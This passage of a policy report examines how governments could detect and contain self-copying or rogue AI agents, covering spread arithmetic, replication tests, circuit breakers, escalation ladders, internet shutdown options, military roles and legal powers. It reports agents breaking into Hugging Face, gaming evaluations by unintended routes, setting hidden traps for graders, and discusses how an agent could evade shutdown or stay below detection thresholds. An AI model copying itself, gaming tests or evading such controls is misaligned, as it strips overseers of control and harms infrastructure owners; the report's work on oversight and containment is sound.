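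Uganda, which came under the same declaration, had found no new cases since 16 July by the time of WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The comparison with the DRC isn't entirely fair, because Uganda's first two confirmed cases were travellers from the DRC, which already had cases in at least three districts. Still, the result depended heavily on each country's ability to respond. In 2014 only 64 countries told WHO that they had the basic capacities the Regulations require. Another 81 asked for more time, and 48 did not say.

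A useful rule would therefore set a deadline for the agency that receives a report as well as for the developer that files it. A named official at the agency should have to decide within a fixed number of hours whether to act, and write down the reasons. The official also needs options short of declaring a national emergency, such as sending two investigators or asking cloud companies to check a list of addresses.

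The panel also considered whether a new agency should take over health emergencies. It estimated that creating one would take one to two years and cost at least $100 million, plus at least $100 million a year in overheads. The new agency would still have depended on WHO's experts, so the panel preferred to repair WHO. A national response body for agents would be much smaller, but it would also depend on existing experts, which is another reason to place it inside an existing agency.

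### Illustration: how fast self-copying agents could spread

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the number of people each patient infects. The outbreak grows if that number is above one and dies out if it is below one. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that copies itself, including its model, onto other people's computers.

Suppose each copy of an agent makes 0.5 successful copies a day and survives four days on average. It then produces an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 successors. For every existing copy, the population gains 0.5 copies a day and loses 0.25, so it grows at a rate of 0.25 a day. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by that rate, or 0.693 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.8 days.

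Responders could stop the growth by removing copies within two days on average (0.5 × 2 = 1) or by blocking half of the copying (0.25 × 4 = 1). Either measure would only hold the total steady, and shrinking it would take slightly faster removal or slightly more blocking. The table starts with 100 copies.

| Successful copies per day | Average survival | Successors per copy | Growth | Expected total after 14 days |
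|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 days | 2 | Doubles every 2.8 days | About 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 3 days | 1.5 | Doubles every 4.2 days | About 1,030 |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 1 | Steady | 100 |
| 0.25 | 4 days | 1 | Steady | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 days | 0.5 | Halves every 2.8 days | About 3 |

The calculation assumes that every copy faces the same chance of removal each day, starts copying at once and always finds another suitable computer. It also assumes that the agents don't speed up when responders begin to remove them. If every copy instead survived exactly four days, the total would double in about 1.7 days, because none would disappear early, but the two-day threshold would be the same.

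Average survival time can hide the copies that cause the most trouble. If responders removed nine out of ten copies after one day but took 20 days to remove the tenth, the average survival time would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 days, and the population would still grow. The Conficker worm similarly lasted on computers that nobody cleaned.

Speed matters most at the start. With the first row's figures, a single copy has a 50% chance of leaving no lasting descendants, because it may vanish before copying itself. For ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

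### What tests of self-copying have found

METR described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which agents gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down. The best evidence at the time came from tests of separate steps. AISI's *RepliBench* divided the process into four abilities: obtaining the model's files, obtaining money or computing power, installing a working copy, and keeping it running outside human control. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use.

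According to AISI, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The models were still weakest at the later steps, installing copies and keeping them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It added that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to copy itself without being asked.

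In May 2026 researchers at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the steps in one continuous sequence (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). They told agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both were installing a different, freely downloadable model because they had no access to their own files. A small downloadable model copied itself in 33% of runs, on one specialised chip that rents for $1–2 an hour. It also spread through a chain of servers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

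The servers were much easier targets than most real servers. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and a stored login that gave further access, and the researchers gave the agent each server's address. Outside the test, an agent would have to find vulnerable computers with suitable chips, which the researchers think is probably the main obstacle. The reported success rates also exclude refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33%, but it refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in only 12, or about 15% of all runs.

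These rates also help to show how many attempts an agent would need to spread. A larger downloadable model succeeded in 19% of runs on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy made only one attempt with a 6% chance of success, it would produce 0.06 successors on average, and the chain would soon end. At that rate, each copy would need to make about 17 attempts to keep the number of copies steady. Nobody has measured how many attempts an agent could make on the open internet before someone noticed.

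Detection would probably have to become much faster. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At the illustration's rate of 0.5 copies a day, a copy that survived ten days would make five copies of itself. An agent carrying a large model has to move a huge file and then keep expensive chips busy, which could reveal it, but many companies do both every day for legitimate reasons. Participants in the NIST workshop also warned that agent failures might outpace human responders, according to MeriTalk.

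Some developers now monitor this ability less formally than before. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger a higher level of safeguards, and that OpenAI still researches it but no longer makes releases depend on it. The federal guidance, however, specifically names the copying of model files as a channel for operators to restrict, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A public body would still need its own regular tests, much as health laboratories keep testing for diseases that are currently rare.

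### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a virus, an AI agent might change its behaviour if it can read that a quarantine has been announced. In AISI's replication tests, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused the task. Rerunning an agent is therefore less reliable than testing a virus in a laboratory. Logs from the time of the incident are better evidence, because an agent that behaves well in front of investigators may have behaved quite differently on a real server.

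Viruses mutate as they spread, but software can make exact copies of itself. This helps responders, because every identical copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and a developer that kept the original has an exact specimen to study. But a copy needs no time to incubate or grow, and the software around the model can vary. In the Palisade tests, agents set up their copies in many different ways, so a search for one setup would have missed most of them.

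In some of those runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, where anyone can get it, instead of copying it from the computer the agent was on. Cleaning every infected server would not remove that source, just as treating every patient doesn't remove a virus that also lives in animals. But responders could also contact Hugging Face, which might be able to see where the downloads went.

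The moral difference between containing disease and containing AI agents is greatest in isolation. A quarantined person may have done nothing wrong and may not be ill, yet loses their freedom, and often their income, to protect others. The Regulations require respect for people's dignity and human rights, and in many countries a court can review the order. Because a server has no freedom to lose, responders can isolate one on weaker evidence, provided that they first find out who depends on it. They should take more care with a server that holds a hospital's prescriptions than with one that an agent rented the night before.

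Broad restrictions can also backfire. In May 2026 WHO advised against closing borders because people would use informal crossings that officials can't monitor. Similarly, if banks or cloud companies banned all agents, users might disguise their agents as people. It would probably be better to restrict only the model or accounts involved in an incident and let other agents continue to identify themselves.

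### When people's health is at risk

Public health agencies would have a direct role if an agent disabled a hospital's computers. Engineers would look for the agent while health officials moved patients, diverted ambulances and helped staff to work on paper. English hospitals had to do much of this in 2017, when the WannaCry worm locked their computers. Health officials can start this work before anyone knows whether an agent, a criminal or a faulty update caused the failure. Afterwards, they would also be the right people to count the deaths and missed treatments, which engineers would probably leave out of their reports.

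An agent could also create a biological risk, though the best-known incidents of 2026 did not. The evidence comes from tests of how well models help people. By late 2025, every leading model that AISI tested was better than human experts at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. These results are mainly a reason to worry about people who want to cause harm, and do not show that an agent would begin such work by itself.

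An AI agent that runs experiments for a biotechnology company might order or grow something that nobody asked for, because it seemed useful for the task. The health agency should lead the response as long as anyone may have been exposed. It would test the material, find out who had handled it, watch those people for symptoms and isolate them if necessary, as it would after any laboratory accident.

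The health agency would need to know exactly what the agent had ordered and what the machines had done with it. The agent's own record might be the only complete account, so engineers would have to save a copy for health officials before wiping the system.

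## Studies of large-scale containment and the role of the armed forces

In every well-documented incident of 2026, the operator could switch off its own agents. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a simple off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. A few studies examine what a government could do if an agent had spread so widely that neither its developer nor its cloud provider could stop it.

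How hard an AI system is to shut down depends mainly on where its copies run. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that a system that stays in data centres is fairly easy to shut down. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that has spread across large numbers of personal computers, since responders would first have to find it. They think governments already have the technology to track shipments of AI chips and inspect data centres, but that chips able to report their own location securely are a long way off.

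These studies consist of reasoning and engineering analysis. Nobody has tried the larger measures at full scale against an agent, and a realistic trial of some of them would itself be a disaster. Agreement between the researchers is also weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be, because they know one another's work well. Michael Vermeer, who wrote RAND's assessment of global options, helped write its report on the exercises with presidential advisers, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's assessment.

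### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 covers only loss of control in the strict sense. He sets aside scenarios in which regaining control is impossible, since no response plan would help. Governments can only prevent those in advance, for example by giving power stations a physical shutdown switch that nobody can override through a computer. He divides the remaining scenarios, in which people can regain control but at extreme cost, into accidental and adversarial cases.

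Loss of control can be adversarial, where an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it, or accidental, where people lose control because of how systems are connected or how heavily society relies on them. For example, agents from several companies might react to one another so quickly that they use up a region's electricity or drain the cash from a financial market before anyone can understand what is happening and intervene. Gruetzemacher also counts as accidental the case of a society that has relied on AI for so long that it can no longer manage without it. That example fits badly with the others, because switching the systems off would not bring back the lost skills.

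Responders contain an agent by cutting off something it needs. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, roughly in order of how much harm shutting each one down would do to everyone else. He sorts containment measures into three classes.

| Class | What it affects | Accidental cases | Adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast agents can act, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating chosen systems, using other AI systems against the agent |
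| 1 | Networks and many data centres | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, dividing a national network into sections, emergency control of computing power | Restricting or shutting down networks, denying the agent computing power, joint action with other countries |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure, such as electricity and factories | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure that crosses borders | Shutting off power and production, and accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse |

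The known incidents of 2026 needed nothing above Class 0, but the next step up would probably be large. Gruetzemacher expects that an agent that has spread beyond one data centre will usually be in many places, and rarely in just two or three. A response body that has practised only with a single cooperative company would be poorly prepared for that.

How capable an agent is and how far it has spread are separate problems. A very capable agent that has only just escaped may depend on a few machines that responders can identify. Gruetzemacher considers this a short and urgent opportunity, because the agent has not yet set up backups. By contrast, a swarm of fairly simple agents on home devices and rented servers may be hard to eradicate even though each one is easy to defeat. Class 1 measures work only against an adversary that depends on machines the authorities can reach, so the authorities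 would have to check that it does before relying on these measures.

Copies of an agent may also survive and start again when containment ends, so Gruetzemacher wants responders to keep countermeasures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The surest methods he suggests are leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely or replacing the affected equipment. He doubts that any government would do either unless the damage had already been enormous.

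### Circuit breakers and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases. These stop a system automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. His examples include the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor and the halts that US stock exchanges impose when prices collapse. The exchanges measure falls in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the previous day's closing price. The thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the US securities regulator's website for investors.

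If the index closed at 6,000 on Monday, Tuesday's thresholds would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800, which are falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall to either of the first two levels before 3.25 pm halts trading for 15 minutes. A fall to 4,800 closes the market for the rest of the day. Trading continues after a late fall of less than 20%, according to a summary by JD Supra, a legal publisher, prompted by the halt of 9 March 2020.

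No official has to decide anything during the crash, which matters because a crash can be over in minutes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped to cause a 15-minute collapse that cost about $1 trillion, according to an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A short halt can break this cycle of reactions because the programs do nothing to evade it. People can start trading again once they have worked out what happened.

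However, the breakers did not trip in 2010, because the Dow Jones index fell by only about 9% and the lowest threshold was then 10%. The SEC, the US securities regulator, brought in the present thresholds and the broader index in February 2013. Regulators could make that correction because they had decades of price records. No such records exist for AI agents, and it isn't clear what a circuit breaker for them should measure. It could track new copies per hour, spending on computing power or messages between agents, but ordinary business could cause a jump in any of these.

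An adversary could also learn the threshold and stay just below it. If it tripped the breaker, it might use the pause to prepare for the restart. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends authorised escalation against an adversary. Responders start with a narrow measure, such as isolating one system, and move to broader ones if it fails. A more senior official has to approve each step, and no step ends automatically. He borrows the idea from nuclear strategy's escalation ladders, but its main purpose here is to keep the response proportionate.

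Circuit breakers are also politically easier to adopt than escalation plans. Companies and regulators could install them now, because similar devices already exist in markets and power grids. Planning for escalation requires a national security process to decide who has the authority to order each action.

Responders might not know at first which kind of case they faced, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not explain how to tell. The July attack had features of both. OpenAI has described much of the agents' behaviour as attempts to get a good test score by unintended routes, which sounds accidental. But the agents also worked together in ways that nobody had planned, and OpenAI's repairs did not keep them off the internet for long. The sensible order in either case is to trip a circuit breaker first, then begin to escalate if the agent gets around it.

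Gruetzemacher hopes that credible containment measures would also deter an AI system from trying to escape. The July attack gives some reason to doubt this. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, reports that some agents set hidden traps to watch for whoever was grading them, although they understood that this could end their own run. One reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational. Threatening to shut down a single copy is unlikely to deter such an agent. Threatening the whole group might still work, but there is no evidence either way.

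Developers already use simple circuit breakers that call in a person when an agent crosses a threshold. SIPRI notes that these safeguards usually cover a single company's agents, and that no framework requires companies to test how their agents behave together. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. The organisation should run the drill on agents working as a team before giving them access to any real system. The drill needs few resources and would test Class 0 measures directly, though an agent that stops in a drill might not stop in an emergency.

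Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that tampering with one disconnects the system. That is a good rule for a test server, but on a hospital network it would let anyone who can damage the breaker shut down the hospital, so a manual backup should be in place first.

### Three options with global reach

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an AI system that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He chose three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. He left out cutting the power to data centres because it would be hard to do worldwide, but he thinks more limited measures of this kind would probably be better wherever responders can identify the targets.

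#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. The pulse would not reliably destroy the computers running an AI system. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres often have similar protection. The effect depends on so many details that Vermeer thinks nobody could know it without setting off a weapon.

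It would also take many weapons. One explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

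The pulse would probably do more harm to power lines than to well-protected computers. People might lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI system, while the system restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, which seems to understate the case against it.

#### Shutting down the internet

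An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies of an AI agent from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways to do it. The first would disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks. The US government would need to control nearly all of the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also detect the disruption and reverse it.

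A second approach would shut down the internet's central directory, which translates domain names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, and nine of them are American. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries, so Vermeer considers this the more manageable approach. But many networks keep their own copies of the directory, which would go on working for about a day. An AI system could also store the numerical addresses and do without the names, which exist mainly for people's convenience.

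Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and cutting important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could travel through satellites and private networks. Disconnecting the internet completely would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

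Any of these methods would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies. None would remove any copies of the AI system, so responders would still have to find and delete them without using the internet to coordinate.

#### AI tools

The last option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto computers and use up the capacity that the rogue system needs. He also describes a "hunter/killer" that would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. A hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. This advantage might make up for limits that the hunter's operators placed on it.

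Hunter systems and digital vermin would do less direct damage than a blackout, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work than the other options, though he calls them highly speculative. A hunter may need as much independence as its target to keep up, which could leave responders with a second system they can't control. Digital vermin would ideally have a built-in kill switch, but the rogue system might find and use it. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly for neutralisation, because they can't cut off power or computing capacity as quickly as his other measures can.

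Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on plans made with other countries. His conclusion about existing tools covers only measures that one country could take alone at short notice. He did not assess national and local shutdowns that several governments had agreed on in advance, which might work much better.

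### What the armed forces could add

Civilians control most of the infrastructure that would have to be shut down. Private companies own the data centres, the main network connections and much of the electricity supply, and health and local authorities would deal with the consequences of a shutdown. The US military runs two of the twelve organisations responsible for the internet's central directory, but this would not let it close the directory alone. The armed forces would mostly support civilian agencies at home, where the law usually limits what soldiers may do.

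The armed forces could contribute intelligence, since military and electronic intelligence agencies watch foreign networks that a developer or police force can't see. The roughly 50 participants in the RAND exercises run by Smith and colleagues wanted a quick way to find out who owned an agent and whether its attack was an accident. They also wanted to capture a copy of the model and study it. Intelligence officers might obtain a copy, but would probably still need the developer's help to understand it.

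Military cyber units could also act against servers abroad, and the US Army already uses AI agents in its cyber work. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command began building a workforce of agents in April 2026 and uses them for defence and attack. Its commander says that people check all of the agents' work for now, and that the agents will gain autonomy as they prove reliable.

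The same command is also seeking a tool that would act with much less supervision. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed documents about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The planned agents would enter an enemy network, find targets, copy themselves onto nearby computers and later delete themselves. They would contact the Army as little as possible. According to the project's page, quoted in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security, 2026), they "must operate with minimal human oversight". Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working version exists.

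A tool like this has many of the capabilities Vermeer's hunter would need, but it would also be an obvious source of control incidents. Experts warned Biddle that the agents might pass through the networks of a water company or small business on the way to their target. If an agent rarely contacts its operator, the operator may not notice that it has gone too far and may be unable to recall it. War on the Rocks argues that defence organisations should deal with such risks before groups of agents enter the chain of command. Any military unit with a role in containment should at least report incidents involving its own agents to someone outside the unit.

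The armed forces' logistics would be more useful after a large shutdown than their weapons. They can move generators, fuel, food and engineers when ordinary deliveries fail, though civilian agencies would still have to set priorities, such as which hospitals get generators first. Gruetzemacher worries particularly about food and medicine, because modern supply chains depend heavily on computers. He also argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people can get through it.

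The last contribution is continuity of government, the plans and facilities that let leaders keep working after a catastrophe. Participants in one of the RAND exercises thought an agent might have compromised normal telecommunications and wanted a trusted alternative. Military networks and protected command posts could provide one if the agent had not entered them too. Gruetzemacher is sceptical of existing continuity plans because governments must prepare for an almost unimaginable disaster under ordinary political pressures. Participants also asked for rules of engagement, which would tell a military unit in advance what it may do to an autonomous agent.

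### When another state sees an attack

The electromagnetic pulse carries the clearest danger of mistaken escalation. Vermeer warns that the launch would look exactly like a nuclear first strike unless the United States had convincingly explained its intentions, and even friendly countries might retaliate.

A cyber operation could cause the same misunderstanding on a smaller scale. Suppose an American agent has copied itself to servers in another country, and a US military unit breaks into those servers to delete it. The foreign government sees military software destroying data on its territory and may never see the agent. If the software deletes itself afterward, as the ECHOTRIBBLE agents would, it destroys evidence that could have shown what the unit was doing.

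The other government might even expect sabotage. Barnett and colleagues describe a strategy, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. A country that takes this threat seriously would have good reason to see an intrusion into its data centres as an attack on its AI programme.

Governments could also mistake an accident for an attack. Participants in the RAND exercises would have treated a Chinese cyberattack on this scale as an act of war and moved to deter China around Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. If an American agent damaged Chinese power stations, China's government would face a similar choice with even less access to the developer's records.

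SIPRI describes how automated defences could make this worse. Two states might each use agents in cyber operations, and each agent might learn that more aggressive behaviour gets better results. A containment operation could set off the other side's agents before either government had discussed it.

Before acting abroad, a government should normally contact the other state, identify the servers, explain how long the operation will last and ask the local authorities to carry it out themselves. Participants in all four RAND exercises considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a private line to Beijing, which the new US–China incident channel might provide. A warning alone may not be believable, because a country planning an attack could send the same message. The developer's records would make it more believable, especially if they let foreign experts confirm that the agent on their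 servers matches the one from a particular test in the United States.

Warning takes time, and the information could leak to the agent. While the discussions continue, a government can take measures that make sense whoever is responsible. Participants listed measures such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that an attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. Other countries have little reason to feel attacked if a government does these things at home. Participants also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, but moving troops for that purpose could look like preparing for war.

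### False alarms and delay

Automatic measures will sometimes stop systems that are working normally. Suppose 1,000 data centres each have a circuit breaker with a one-in-10,000 chance of tripping by mistake on any given day. There would be an average of 36.5 false alarms a year (1,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000). If two real incidents also trip a breaker that year, about 95% of the stops will be mistakes (36.5 ÷ 38.5). This may be acceptable if each stop pauses the agents in one data centre for 15 minutes, but not if each stop causes a blackout.

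For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures. He makes an exception for extreme cases in which people might no longer be able to order a shutdown, but would set a very high threshold for them.

Delay is also risky, especially against agents that copy themselves. In the earlier illustration, the number of copies doubled every 2.8 days. At that rate, 100 copies would become about 128 if responders took one more day to verify an alarm, and about 570 if they took another week. The extra 28 might make little difference if they were all in the same data centre, but if one had reached a country that refused to cooperate, responders might have lost their chance to use Class 0 measures.

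Gruetzemacher suggests that a measure is justified once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the measure would cause. This rule should discourage panic, but a strict version that counted only damage already done would make officials wait too long. Suppose an agent has caused $1 million of damage, the total doubles every 2.8 days, and restricting the national network would cost $1 billion. The damage would reach that threshold after about ten doublings, or 28 days, and would reach $2 billion less than three days later.

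Officials should compare the cost of a measure with the damage it could still prevent, and allow for the chance that the alarm is false. If there is a 10% chance that the alarm is real, a measure that costs $1 billion is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $10 billion of damage in a real case. At the same odds, isolating a data centre for $1 million is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $10 million of damage in a real case. Responders can therefore use small, reversible measures on weak evidence and look for better evidence while those measures are in force.

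Participants in the RAND exercises said that uncertainty about further attacks would lead them to act more aggressively, even if this was disruptive. They also admitted that they did not know which systems they could shut down separately or what the wider effects would be. Leaders without that information might either do nothing or do far too much, so somebody should work out the likely harm from each measure in advance.

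For a Class 2 shutdown, Gruetzemacher wants extremely strong evidence and approval from the highest political level, because billions of people could lose access to food, water or medical care. But he doubts such evidence would arrive quickly. He also suggests emergency plans might need to make shutdown the default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. That would be very dangerous, since a storm or an ordinary cyberattack can also cut off communication with them. It would be safer to name several deputies in advance and give each a way to communicate that does not depend on the internet.

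## Legal powers to search, shut down and delete

Officials need a law that allows them to isolate a data centre. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep and when the system may run again.

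To monitor or contain an AI agent, a government might need to demand information, enter a computer remotely, order a company to stop a system, delete software from someone else's machine, or restrict a network. Older laws provide some of these powers, but legislators wrote most of them with criminals, foreign enemies or wars in mind, and they are poorly suited to an agent that acts without anyone's instructions.

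### Whether an undirected break-in is a crime

Police powers mostly depend on a suspected crime. The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have committed a felony, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on the website of Representative Ted Lieu. But the CFAA applies to people who act with a particular state of mind, and it isn't clear whose state of mind counts when an AI agent carries out the act.

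*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests using the part of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to switch off a capable model's safeguards, leave it a route to the internet and tell it to hack.

Recklessness is enough only for the damage, which weakens this argument. The access still has to be intentional, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite also involved intentional access. A court upheld the conviction of the Morris worm's author although he had not meant to cause damage, but he had released the worm so that it would enter other people's computers. In a 2021 case, a court let a claim against Porsche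 proceed over a software update that caused unintended damage, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system breaks into a computer.

A prosecutor would have the strongest case against a company that saw its agents getting out and carried on. OpenAI's decision to restart its cyber evaluations days before the July attack may have been careless, but even if the company foresaw a break-in, that would not mean it intended one. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI but does not change what they have to prove.

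Victims may do better in a civil court. The CFAA lets them sue, but they also have to show a violation of the act. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, only that a failure to take reasonable care caused the loss, but US courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. The National Law Review expects the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 to become the benchmark for reasonable care. Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies on such cases, recommend recording every decision to reduce a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. The same record could help the victim if it shows that staff knew of the danger.

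State attorneys general are also applying consumer protection and privacy laws to AI incidents, as Miller (2026) reports in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws*. These measures all make the company pay, since an agent has no money or legal personality. But damages come long after the agent has stopped, and a response body needs powers it can use the same day.

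### Demanding information

US prosecutors can use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes, to subpoena a developer's records. This works well for an undirected agent because a grand jury can investigate on suspicion alone, or to make sure that nobody has broken the law. The developer can ask a judge to cancel an unreasonable subpoena. But federal rules keep grand jury evidence secret, so prosecutors might not be able to share an agent's trajectory with its victims or with an agency trying to prevent a repeat.

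The Stored Communications Act protects the records of a cloud company's customers. Investigators can get a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses with a subpoena, but they normally need a warrant from a judge to get the contents of a server. A provider may volunteer records if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but that exception wouldn't cover an agent that is only renting computers.

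CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, can subpoena an internet provider to find out who owns a vulnerable system connected with critical infrastructure, so that it can warn the owner. It doesn't need to suspect a crime, but it can't use this power to get a developer's logs.

The European Commission has broader powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. The Commission can use these powers even if no crime has been committed. However, the Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those that companies use for research,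 development or prototyping before release. OpenAI could therefore have disputed a demand for the records of the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Entering a computer remotely

Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a US judge can usually issue search warrants only for the judge's own district. Since December 2016, a judge has also been able to authorise remote searches outside it if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if an investigation concerns hacked and damaged computers in at least five districts. Investigators must show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and make reasonable efforts to notify the owner.

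Investigators should find it easy to justify a warrant in the first hours, because an agent's break-in looks like a human thief's. It gets harder once the developer confirms that nobody told the agent to do it, so their case may weaken as they learn more about what happened. A court might still accept that they need to rule out a human culprit, but that argument will not last throughout a long operation.

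The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act doesn't help much when an American company loses control of its software, because the Act requires the target to be a foreign power or someone acting for one.

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is more flexible. It allows "equipment interference", or getting into a computer or phone to obtain information. A minister issues the warrant to an intelligence agency, or a chief constable issues it to the police. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. In an urgent case the operation can start before approval, but the commissioner must decide within three working days. The grounds include national security and, for some police warrants, preventing death or injury, so officials would not always have to identify a criminal. Anyone who believes they were a target can complain to a special tribunal.

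### Ordering a company to stop

CISA can issue binding directives, and in an emergency it can act on a reasonably suspected threat without knowing who is behind it, so an agent that no one is directing would qualify. The directives bind only federal civilian agencies, though they also cover systems that contractors run for those agencies. They don't cover the Pentagon's or the intelligence agencies' own systems. CISA could tell the State Department to block an agent's addresses or stop using a model, but it couldn't tell OpenAI or a cloud company to switch anything off.

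The US has come closest to shutting down a leading model through trade law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect a global kill switch.

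Someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards; the models had not acted on their own. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and tells one company that it needs an export licence. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security explains.

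Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that the letter named two provisions as the order's legal basis, though Perez describes that basis as unstated. One provision allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and Commerce had never before used it to restrict every foreigner in the world.

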